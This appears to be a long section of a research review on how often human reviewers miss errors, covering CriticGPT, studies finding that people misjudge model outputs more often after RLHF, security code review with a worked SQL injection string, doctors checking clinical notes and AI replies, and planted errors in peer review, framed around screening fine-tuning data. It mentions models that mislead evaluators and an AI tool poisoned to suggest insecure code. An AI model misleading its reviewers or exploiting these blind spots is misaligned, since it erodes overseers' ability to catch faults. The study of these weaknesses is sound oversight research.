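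Annotators who had CriticGPT's help sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem it had invented, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). When OpenAI later introduced a newer code reviewer that can run code and read a whole project, it described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment.

### Faults in answers rated "flawless"

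McAleese and colleagues also studied what annotators had missed in ordinary work, rather than in tests with planted bugs. They had CriticGPT criticise a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without AI criticism, a second annotator gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

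The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% covers all the "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of the "flawless" answers, then 24% of those is 6% of the whole set, the same share that unaided annotators found. If it reported a problem in every answer, the aided reviewers found four times as many faults. The difference between the two percentages therefore mixes the effect of seeing a criticism with the effect of choosing suspicious answers to recheck.

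Either figure could also include mistaken verdicts. A contractor who reads a confident criticism may accept a fault that isn't there, and an unaided annotator may mark down a good answer. But the second annotator probably missed some faults too. If they caught half of the serious faults and raised no false alarms, 12% of the "flawless" answers would actually be seriously flawed.

Both percentages give the share of approved answers that were bad, so neither is a miss rate, which is the share of bad answers that reviewers approved. If annotators approved 900 of 1,000 answers and 6% of those, or 54, were seriously flawed, their catch rate would depend on how many of the 100 rejected answers were also flawed. It would be 50% if 54 were flawed and about 65% if all 100 were. Still, the 6% figure shows that a substantial number of poor answers can pass a first review in a professional operation.

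### Whether more time or better annotators would help

These annotators may have missed wrong answers because they were rushed, or because they were the wrong people for the job. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, they had three minutes and typically used all of it, but most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read the passage. The right answer could be found, since people without a time limit had produced the answer key. The time limit probably explains much of the low catch rate, but not why the rate fell after RLHF, because the limit was the same for both versions of the model.

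The programmers were less hurried. They spent an average of 540 of their 600 seconds on programs written before RLHF and 558 on those written after it. They also wrote slightly more tests for the later programs but still made more mistakes on them, so reduced effort can't explain the result.

People in other studies had no time pressure and still missed most of the faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's labelers write summaries that answered a question about a longer text. In some summaries, the labeler deliberately included a flaw that would be hard to detect. Another labeler then listed everything wrong with the summary. These reviewers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. The summary's writer then checked whether the list included the deliberate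 flaw.

The labelers found the flaw in a summary 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when they could consult eight AI-written criticisms. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the unaided rate is about 17% to 37%. The labelers could probably understand most of these summaries. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the task as not actually difficult and says people need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

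The 27% is a strict measure because it counts only the deliberate flaw. A labeler who missed that flaw might have objected to something else, and a developer who deletes flagged rows would remove the summary either way. But for each misleading summary, the unaided labelers made an average of only 0.62 criticisms that its writer accepted as valid, so at most 62% of the summaries can have received one. The labelers were also told to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so even without a time limit, some may have stopped before they reached the passage that exposed the flaw.

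A lack of time alone probably doesn't explain the misses, given this result and the 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors spent on each piece of code. Extra time helps a reviewer who knows what to check and still has something left to read or test.

One version of the second charge, that the studies used the wrong annotators, is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Inattention was a serious problem among the crowdworkers who checked hotel blurbs. But Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers whose earlier clients had approved all their work, and paid them a median of over £13 an hour. Their first round of annotation included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown, and the annotators rated these below the other text on the screen more than 97% of the time. Attentive people can evidently notice that a text is off topic and still overlook a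 false statement in it.

Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after RLHF. It rose for 71% of the readers with the first reward, for 76% with the second, and for 90% of the programmers, so the higher average probably wasn't due to a few gullible people. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the readers (p = 0.003 in both cases). The evidence is weaker for the programmers because there were only ten of them (p = 0.049).

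Better reviewers than the ones in these studies surely exist. McAleese and colleagues describe their contractors as representative of the experienced people who label data for ChatGPT, not as the best reviewers anyone could hire. Their results are therefore good evidence about typical commercial review but weak evidence about review by specialists. Neither they nor Wen and colleagues compared annotators of different ability.

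Even so, some comparisons may be too hard for experienced contractors. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques of the solutions made no significant difference. The result shows that qualified reviewers can be close to guessing on part of a dataset, but it doesn't describe ordinary data, because the researchers had searched for pairs that people would struggle with.

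### Errors that annotators recognise only when shown

*JuICE* (2026), a more recent study, separates lack of knowledge from failure to notice errors. It collects cultural and language errors from 1,050 long answers that language models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop, but any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, set in Indonesia, jasmine is a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

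Two native speakers from a group of 44 independently marked the errors in each answer, and so did two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The two speakers then reviewed the marked passages and kept an error found by one of them only if the other agreed, and an error found by a model only if both agreed.

The final collection has 7,470 errors, or about 7.1 per answer. Human annotators identified an average of 2.26 per answer in the first round, so a single annotator noticed at most about a third of the errors that native speakers later accepted. Both people recognised most of the rest once a model had pointed them out, which means they had the knowledge to judge these errors but hadn't used it.

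Some of that agreement may be unwarranted, because seeing a passage marked as wrong can make a doubtful objection look reasonable. That would make the annotators' catch rate look too low. The total also leaves out errors that everyone missed, which makes the rate look too high.

None of the models the researchers tested caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. People were better at noticing details that were plausible but out of place, which made up 46.5% of the errors they found, compared with 24.0% of GPT-5.1's and 39.1% of Gemini's. In the Bengali answers, most of the errors that people marked were plain language mistakes. The researchers suggest that these obvious errors may have drawn attention away from subtler ones. If the same happens with training data, reviewers could miss more of the serious faults in a dataset with many spelling mistakes than in one with few.

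Cultural slips are milder than bad medical advice, so catch rates for one may not apply to the other. These answers also contain several errors each, which gives anyone reviewing whole rows more chances to notice one. A reviewer who has a 32% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, has about a 93% chance of noticing at least one of seven. The same reviewer would miss a single error, like the aspirin recommendation for a nosebleed, about two times in three.

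## What developers miss in insecure code

Unlike an ordinary bug, which gives wrong results in normal use, a security vulnerability can cause no trouble until an attacker sends the program input chosen to exploit it. A reviewer who runs insecure code, or checks that it does what the user asked for, may therefore miss the vulnerability. In BaxBench, a test in which language models write the server side of web applications, roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

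### A database query built from user text

The best-known flaw of this kind is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the flaw arises when a program builds a query by pasting in text that a user typed. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave developers a Java function with this flaw to review. The function takes an employee's ID and looks up that person's level in the company. It builds the query like this:

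`"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"`

If the ID is 1042, the database receives `employeeID='1042'` and returns one row. If nobody has that ID, the function raises an error, as its documentation promises. Ordinary tests would pass in both cases. But suppose someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID. The database then receives this condition:

`WHERE employeeID='' OR '1'='1'`

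The first quotation mark in the input closes the text meant to hold the ID, and the rest of the input becomes part of the query. No employee has an empty ID, but '1'='1' is true for every row, so the query returns the whole table. The function then reports the level of the first employee in the results. In other programs, the same mistake can let an attacker past a login page or expose private records.

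To object to this line, a reviewer has to know that quotation marks in SQL mark where a piece of text begins and ends. The reviewer also has to ask whether an outsider could choose the ID, which isn't clear from the function alone. A reviewer who knows the usual remedy, a parameterised query that sends the ID to the database separately from the command, will notice that it's missing. Many programmers do know all this, because SQL injection is more famous than other flaws and appears in textbooks and even in a popular web comic.

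### Reviews that don't mention security

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. They described the study as research on code review and didn't mention security. For 80 of the participants, the code contained the SQL injection above. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. In a holiday system, for example, a request for minus five days might add five days to someone's allowance. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a mishandled corner case, and participants could see all the code they needed to find either fault.

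Of the people who could have found each fault, 65% found the SQL injection, 52% the ordinary bug and 21% the unchecked number, so a security flaw isn't always harder to find than a bug. The SQL injection and the unchecked number both arise because the program trusts its input, and they have similar remedies. The researchers think the SQL injection was easier to find because reviewers could recognise a familiar attack. Many who found it said it was common and easy to notice, but the experiment had only one example of each flaw, so it can't rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

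People who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why people missed the flaw. If participants had differed mainly in how hard they tried, those who found one would have tended to find the other.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it on the second look. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it on the second look. Some of the others had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

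A warning that a flaw is present contains more information than a developer would have about unreviewed data. The second look may also have helped by itself. No group looked again without a warning, so the two effects can't be separated.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

To test a more realistic instruction, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues later asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that register users for a web service (*Less is More*, 2022). They told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests. One group of 33 received no further instruction. Another group of 41 learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same security instruction and a checklist.

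The code had two flaws. A careful program stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. This program hashed passwords with MD5, an old method so fast that an attacker can try enormous numbers of guesses. The second flaw was that when a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, where anyone with access to the log could read them.

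The table combines the two experiments. In the first two rows, the right-hand column gives the total after the warning and second look, so both columns describe the same people. In the last two rows, the columns describe separate groups, one given no security instruction and one given the instruction but no checklist.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
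|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Passwords hashed with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The groups are small, so the rates are rough. For the password in the log, the 95% interval is about 1% to 15% without the instruction and about 32% to 61% with it. Even so, the instruction clearly made a large difference.

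The 2022 paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in the catch rate. Across both flaws, uninstructed reviewers made 8 of a possible 66 detections (12%), while the three instructed groups made 127 of 234 (54%). The instructed groups' catch rate was therefore about four and a half times as high, though they still missed almost half of the flaws.

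Uninstructed reviewers often said they had focused on other things, such as the code's structure and readability. A few said that finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed that someone else would assess security. Reviewers may behave similarly on real projects. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. This doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers caught, since most changes may have had none. But Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied the related Chromium OS project, point out that many open-source projects have large numbers of vulnerabilities after release despite mandatory code review.

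Reviewers who had a checklist did not find significantly more flaws than those who had only the instruction. One checklist had 22 questions and the other had only the seven relevant to this code, but both pointed to the two flaws. Some reviewers read the checklist after finishing the review or didn't consider it at all. Others read it but lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One reviewer saw that the program used MD5 and judged it a good choice.

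Neither experiment measured how often reviewers objected to safe code, so some of the improvement could come from reviewers being more willing to flag code. An older study, described in the University of California, Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, gives some reason to suspect this. Researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a content management system (software for running a website) with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

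### Experience and specific knowledge

Years of experience are a poor predictor of who will find a flaw. Among the 30 hired reviewers, effectiveness varied widely but did not correlate with experience or education. In both of their experiments, Braz and her co-workers found no significant effect of years of professional development after controlling for other differences between participants. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

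Recent practice and habits were somewhat better predictors. In the 2021 experiment, people were more likely to find the flaw if they had reviewed code more often in the past year, or if they said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. In the 2022 study, thinking about vulnerabilities also predicted who found the password in the log, but it had no significant link with noticing MD5 in the main analysis.

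Experience may matter more when people write code than when they review it. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 freelancers recruited through Upwork each built a small web application, and those with more programming experience wrote significantly more secure code. A reviewer can read the code for a login page without thinking about how it stores passwords, a choice the developer had to make.

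Reviewers' explanations of their own results suggest that they needed to know about the particular flaw to find it. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging sensitive information. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason uninstructed reviewers gave for missing MD5, and the main reason among those told to look for security flaws. Reviewers gave these explanations after the researchers had revealed the flaws, so they may have misremembered why they missed them. Still, when the researchers tried out the task on two security engineers, both found both flaws, though one had only two years of professional security experience.

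Two engineers are too few to estimate a catch rate. They had also been told to look for security problems, and they may not be typical of their profession. But the contrast with the main experiment suggests that developers choosing reviewers for insecure code should test whether candidates recognise the relevant flaws, instead of relying on their years of programming experience.

### Confidence in code written with AI

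Developers can also be confident that insecure code is safe. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. According to Jost and colleagues, the study had 47 participants, and those with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it.

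That assistant used an OpenAI model from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of code from current models. Other studies reached different conclusions. Jost and colleagues describe one in which 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with AI help produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In another, with 25 participants, access to GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder of two problems. In Jost and colleagues' own experiment, all participants were told to pay attention to security, and they used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The security of the three groups' code did not differ significantly.

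The 2022 results show that people's confidence in code isn't good evidence that it's safe. A reviewer who marks a snippet as "certainly fine" may not know the flaw. A separate experiment, also described by Jost and colleagues, is closer to the case of covertly harmful data. Among 30 professional developers, those who used an AI tool that had been poisoned to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code. They were writing programs rather than reviewing them, but they could reject each suggestion.

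*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of developers using newer AI assistants, reports on 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One was reading code for updating user profiles and noticed that the AI had taken the user's ID from the request instead of the logged-in session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns, and it raised the risk of attacks that flood a service with traffic. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with output that still had vulnerabilities.

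Two of the 14 participants succeeded (14%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 40%), and only one of them did so by reading the code. The result suggests that developers who use AI-written code don't check it for security by default, like the uninstructed reviewers in the earlier experiments. It doesn't measure how often developers catch flaws when they try to, because some participants never looked.

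### From code reviews to training snippets

A fine-tuning example is usually much shorter than the code in these experiments. Braz and her co-workers used 137 to 160 lines spread over two classes, whereas the file-copying function may take fewer than ten. Having less code to search should help reviewers most with flaws like the password in the log, which several instructed reviewers said they had overlooked. It should help less with MD5, because a reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe will approve it however short the function is.

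Short snippets also lack context. A function that builds a database query may not show where its input comes from, and a reviewer may assume that another part of the program checks it. One participant who missed MD5 had expected the hashing method to be configurable elsewhere. The code in the experiments was self-contained, so reviewers could check most of their assumptions, which may be impossible with an isolated snippet. The developer can reduce this problem by telling reviewers to judge each snippet as if nothing else will protect it, although they will then object more often to code that would be safe in a complete program.

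Reviewers of isolated snippets often have no running system to test. This probably doesn't make the experimental rates too optimistic, because the reviewers in those experiments also judged the code by reading it. But it rules out black-box penetration testing, in which testers attack a running application without looking at its code. The Berkeley dissertation concludes that this method and manual review complement each other. Snippet reviewers can still combine several readings with automatic tools, as Jost and colleagues did to score their participants' programs. Two researchers reviewed every program independently, discussed their disagreements and then ran two scanners to check for anything they had missed.

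Repetition makes the biggest difference, and its effect depends on why people miss a flaw. An insecure-code dataset may contain the same few flaws hundreds of times, but each participant in the experiments saw each flaw once, so the 21% catch rate for MD5 is a share of people. A typical reviewer may have about a one-in-five chance of noticing MD5 each time it appears. If so, and if each chance is independent, someone who reads 20 examples has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one. Alternatively, one reviewer in five may think of MD5 as unsafe and flag nearly every example, while the other four approve them all. Reading more examples would then hardly help, and the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer flags any would stay close to 21%.

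The participants' explanations suggest that the second possibility is closer to the truth for MD5. More people said they had overlooked the password in the log or been looking for something else, so extra examples would probably help more there. A developer worried about unfamiliar flaws should therefore add reviewers with different knowledge before asking the same person to read more rows.

Once someone has recognised a repeated flaw, the other copies can be easy to find. A text search will find every mention of MD5 or of the permission setting 0o777, and a reviewer can then check whether each use is unsafe. A missing check for negative numbers leaves no text to search for, so reviewers have to read every function that accepts a number.

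Reviewers may also flag an insecure snippet for another reason, such as an ordinary bug, and deleting the snippet would remove the security flaw too. The experiments counted only whether people found the vulnerability, so they could understate how many insecure examples a review would remove. Reviewers are unlikely to catch many snippets this way when the code is otherwise correct, as in the file-copying example.

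The three instructed groups are the closest available comparison for a planned security review by general programmers. Across these groups, 46% of participants found the password in the log and 62% found MD5. These rates may be too high for paid reviewers working through thousands of rows. The participants were volunteers who reviewed a single piece of code, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it. The researchers also excluded some participants who made no comments or ignored the questions, but a real review would include verdicts from such people.

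## What doctors and other experts miss in wrong advice

The code-review experiments suggest that people find a flaw more often when they are familiar with that kind of flaw, so a developer who wants to check medical answers might hire doctors. Two studies have tested doctors on text with known medical errors. The doctors caught roughly three quarters of the errors in one study and only a third in the other.

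### Doctors asked to find errors in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of clinical notes, which are doctors' records of a patient's symptoms, test results and treatment. Each note is either correct or contains exactly one error. The researchers asked two doctors to check 569 of the 925 notes in the test set for medical errors. When the doctors found an error, they had to identify the sentence and suggest a correction.

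About two thirds of the test notes came from exam questions for doctors. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote one of the wrong multiple-choice answers into the patient's story. The rest were real notes from University of Washington hospitals, in which medical students replaced a medical term with a similar but wrong one.

One exam-based note describes a 23-year-old who collapses while pitching a baseball game. It lists the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but also records that the patient has no heart murmur, though the condition usually causes one. Both doctors gave the correct diagnosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which is a thickening of the heart muscle. A reader without medical training would find nothing odd in the note.

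The doctors did worse on a note about a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and mild anaemia. In the note, she had a stool test for hidden blood, but according to the answer key, her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. One doctor approved the note. The other missed this error but objected that nobody had followed up an earlier cervical biopsy.

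The table shows the results. The first row comes directly from the paper, and the others are estimates from its figures.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Notes judged correctly | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| Faulty notes flagged (catch rate) | 81% | 71% |
| Correct notes flagged (false-alarm rate) | 22% | 28% |
| Faulty notes in which the doctor identified the right sentence | 66% | 66% |

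The paper gives catch rates for five types of error, and the table weights each type by its share of the test set. The false-alarm rates follow from the catch rates and overall accuracy, assuming that 51.3% of the notes the doctors read were faulty, as in the full test set.

These false-alarm rates are high. The first doctor's d' is about 1.7 and the second's about 1.1, both lower than the 1.8 of the invented reviewer in the earlier example. On the same 10,000 rows, 200 of them bad, the first doctor would correctly flag 162 and raise about 2,200 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable objections to notes marked correct in the answer key, because doctors often disagree about the best next step.

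The first doctor flagged more of the faulty notes, but both doctors identified the right sentence equally often. The difference comes largely from the hospital notes, where the first doctor judged the whole note correctly 76% of the time but chose the right sentence only 42% of the time. The medical students had to make each error in these notes contradict at least two other parts of the text, so the doctor may have noticed a contradiction but picked the wrong sentence as the error. A developer who deletes flagged rows would still remove the note, but one who asks reviewers to correct errors can expect accuracy closer to 66%.

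The first doctor caught 72% to 83% of errors, depending on the type, and the second caught 43% to 82%. The 43% is for notes that named the wrong organism as the cause of an infection. The whole test set has only 18 of these, so the low figure could be due to chance. Both doctors caught about four in five wrong drug recommendations, the kind of error in the answer that suggested aspirin for a nosebleed.

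Each doctor judged enough notes to make their own rates fairly precise, but two doctors are too few to show how much doctors vary. Even these two differed, with the first more accurate on the exam-based notes and the second on the hospital notes.

### Doctors editing AI-written replies to patients

Many clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and a doctor checks each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed those errors before "sending" the replies.

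Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply had a typo in a medicine's name, and one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general information about stomach viruses in response to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

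Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors (25%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%) caught the error in the reply about the child.

Each faulty reply was sent unchanged by 35% to 45% of the doctors, but at least 65% missed the error in it. At least a fifth of the doctors therefore edited each one and left the error in place. These doctors would look careful in a record of edits, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how well someone has reviewed a text.

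In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the many correct drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

Lack of knowledge can't explain all the misses. Primary care doctors know the names of common medicines, but at least 13 of them left the typo in. The study recorded what the doctors corrected, not what they noticed, so some may have seen the typo and assumed the patient would understand. That explanation is much less plausible in the case of a child who needs emergency treatment.

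### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a catch rate.

| | Clinical notes in MEDEC | Replies to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 20, all in primary care |
| Task | Decide whether the note contains an error and find it | Review and edit a reply, then send it |
| Texts with errors | About half | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Amount of text | Hundreds of notes | 18 messages with short replies |
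| Original writer | People | AI |
| Errors | A wrong diagnosis, drug or other decision stated in one sentence | A typo, outdated advice and two overlooked emergencies |
| What counted as a catch | Flagging the note | Correcting the reply |
| Catch rate from random guessing | 50% | Close to 0% |

Neither study isolated any of these differences, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Reading hundreds of notes may have tired the doctors in MEDEC, but most of the other differences would tend to raise their catch rate. Scoring explains part of the gap. In the message study, a doctor had to correct the error to get credit, so the nearest figure in MEDEC is the 66% of faulty notes in which the doctors found the right sentence. That is still about twice the one third that doctors corrected in the replies.

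The remaining gap could arise because errors in the replies were rare, because the doctors had no explicit instruction to look for them, or because they trusted the AI. The task itself could also contribute, since a doctor answering a patient also has to think about tone, length and whether the patient will understand, while MEDEC's doctors only had to find errors.

Reviewing a fine-tuning dataset resembles the tasks in both studies. As in MEDEC, reviewers approve or reject each row and can be told to look for errors. But the rows in the medical advice datasets are AI-written answers to ordinary people's questions, like the replies in the message study, and a mixed dataset may contain mostly good answers. MEDEC is probably the better guide to how well doctors can find errors under the best conditions, and the message study to what happens when they read plausible answers during other work.

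Neither study tested lawyers, accountants or other professionals. Applying these rates to wrong legal or financial advice assumes that such advice is about as hard to judge as medical text. Legal advice may be harder to judge, because the right answer can depend on the user's state or country, which the user may not mention.

### Errors planted in research papers

Journals have tested experts with planted errors on a larger scale. Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal usually asks other researchers in the field to assess it, which is called peer review. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal.

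*Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which 418 to 522 people reviewed each of three papers containing nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers caught an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper and no more than 3.0 in any paper, or 29% to 33%. In an earlier experiment, 221 people reviewed a paper with eight planted weaknesses and mentioned about two of them on average.

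Reviewers of the *BMJ* papers had time to read carefully, spending an average of almost two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. They also knew that the papers were part of a study (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). If that made them more careful, ordinary reviewers would find even fewer errors.

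Reviewers who reported few errors may have noticed others but seen no reason to list them after finding two fatal ones. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the low counts, though, because reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported more of the errors than those who didn't. The most frequently reported error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, was mentioned by more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection and fewer than 40% of the others.

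Some reviewers were much better than others. Reviewers of one of the papers found an average of 2.58 major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If they had all been equally good and had found each error independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. A developer who tests several experts with planted errors can therefore expect to find real differences between them, even if their qualifications look alike.

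Peer reviewers have a broader job than reviewers of training data, because they also judge whether a study is important, original and clearly written. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who assess several qualities at once may judge each less well. A paper is also far longer than a question and its answer, so the *BMJ* results probably understate how often an expert would find one error in a short training example. The results are better evidence that expertise and two hours of reading don't guarantee a thorough search.

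### Whether training helps experts find errors

The *BMJ* trial also tested training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some were given a self-study package, and the rest received no training. The workshop and the package both covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance.

Both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that works to improve scientific publishing. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent. The initial gain was also small, and reviewers overall never averaged more than three of the nine errors.

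Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the training's effect may have been to make them more willing to criticise. The experiment can't distinguish this from better judgement because it included no unaltered papers on which to count false alarms.

Other trials don't suggest a larger effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. *Impact of interventions* combined four trials and found no effect on the overall quality of reviews, although the results varied widely.

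These findings concern short, general training for people who already know their field. Teaching reviewers about one specific fault, such as the danger of using MD5 to store passwords, could still help more. A developer who trains reviewers should test them again some months later, because a good score straight after training may not last.

### Dictated notes, where review removed most errors

Expert review can also work very well. At some hospitals, doctors dictate their notes and software turns the recordings into text. A professional transcriptionist corrects the text, then the doctor reviews and signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 of these notes, at each stage, with the original recordings. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the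 patient's care.

| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

A later paper, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence for human review, in a passage on how clinicians edit and approve AI-drafted notes. But most of the improvement came before the doctors saw the text. Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the rest by about half.

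The transcriptionists had a great advantage over most reviewers because they could listen to the recording. In one note, the software had turned Rapamune, which helps prevent the rejection of a transplanted organ, into verapamil, a heart drug. Without the recording, a reviewer would have to know enough about the patient to question the drug. Other errors were obvious from the text alone, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy".

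OpenAI's labelers missed most of the deliberate flaws in summaries even though they had the original text, so having a source to compare with isn't enough by itself. But they could stop reading early, whereas a transcriptionist presumably has to follow the whole recording. This difference suggests that developers should have reviewers check every claim in a training row against a trusted source wherever one exists.

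The doctors' stage is closer to ordinary review. The doctors knew the patients and had dictated the notes themselves, but some apparently signed them without reading them properly. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had these marks, which any attentive reader would notice. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

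The doctors' results may also understate their ability to spot errors. The transcriptionists had already removed most of the clinically significant errors, leaving only 41 that were probably harder to find than average. The same thing happens when a developer sends a dataset through two rounds of review. The second reviewer may find few faults because the remaining ones are difficult to spot.

Even the people who prepared the answer key missed errors. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 33 notes against a careful transcript of the recording, and each overlooked about 22% of the errors that the other marked. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words. Still, these trained annotators caught only about 80% of the errors when they had the correct text to compare against and didn't have to judge whether the medicine was right.

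### Omissions

Some answers are dangerous because of what they leave out. In the message study, everything in the reply about stomach viruses could have been accurate, and it would still have been the wrong reply to a parent whose child needed emergency treatment. To catch the fault, a doctor had to think about the parent's message first and notice that the reply didn't address the most serious possibility.

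Zhou and colleagues found an omission that reviewers missed at every stage. A doctor had dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", which means "as needed". The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note looks like an ordinary order, but a patient who followed it would take the drug every four hours even without pain.

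Missing words made up 34.7% of all errors in the software's text, 37.7% after the transcriptionists' review and 40.5% in the signed notes. Between the transcriptionists' review and the signed notes, the number of omissions fell by 24% and the number of other errors by 32%. Omissions were therefore somewhat more likely to remain, though many of them didn't change the meaning.

The message study doesn't show a large gap either. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the emergency involving the child, and at least 13 missed the misspelled medicine. With so few doctors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

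Omissions are also common in AI-written text. O'Kane and colleagues report that in AI-drafted clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences contained invented information, while the notes left out content from 3.45% of the sentences in the conversation transcripts. The inventions were more often serious, with 44% classed as major compared with 16.7% of the omissions. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to find because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

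Peer reviewers also struggle to notice when research reports leave out essential details. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This is lower than the catch rate for planted errors in the *BMJ* trial, but the comparison is loose because the papers and methods were different.

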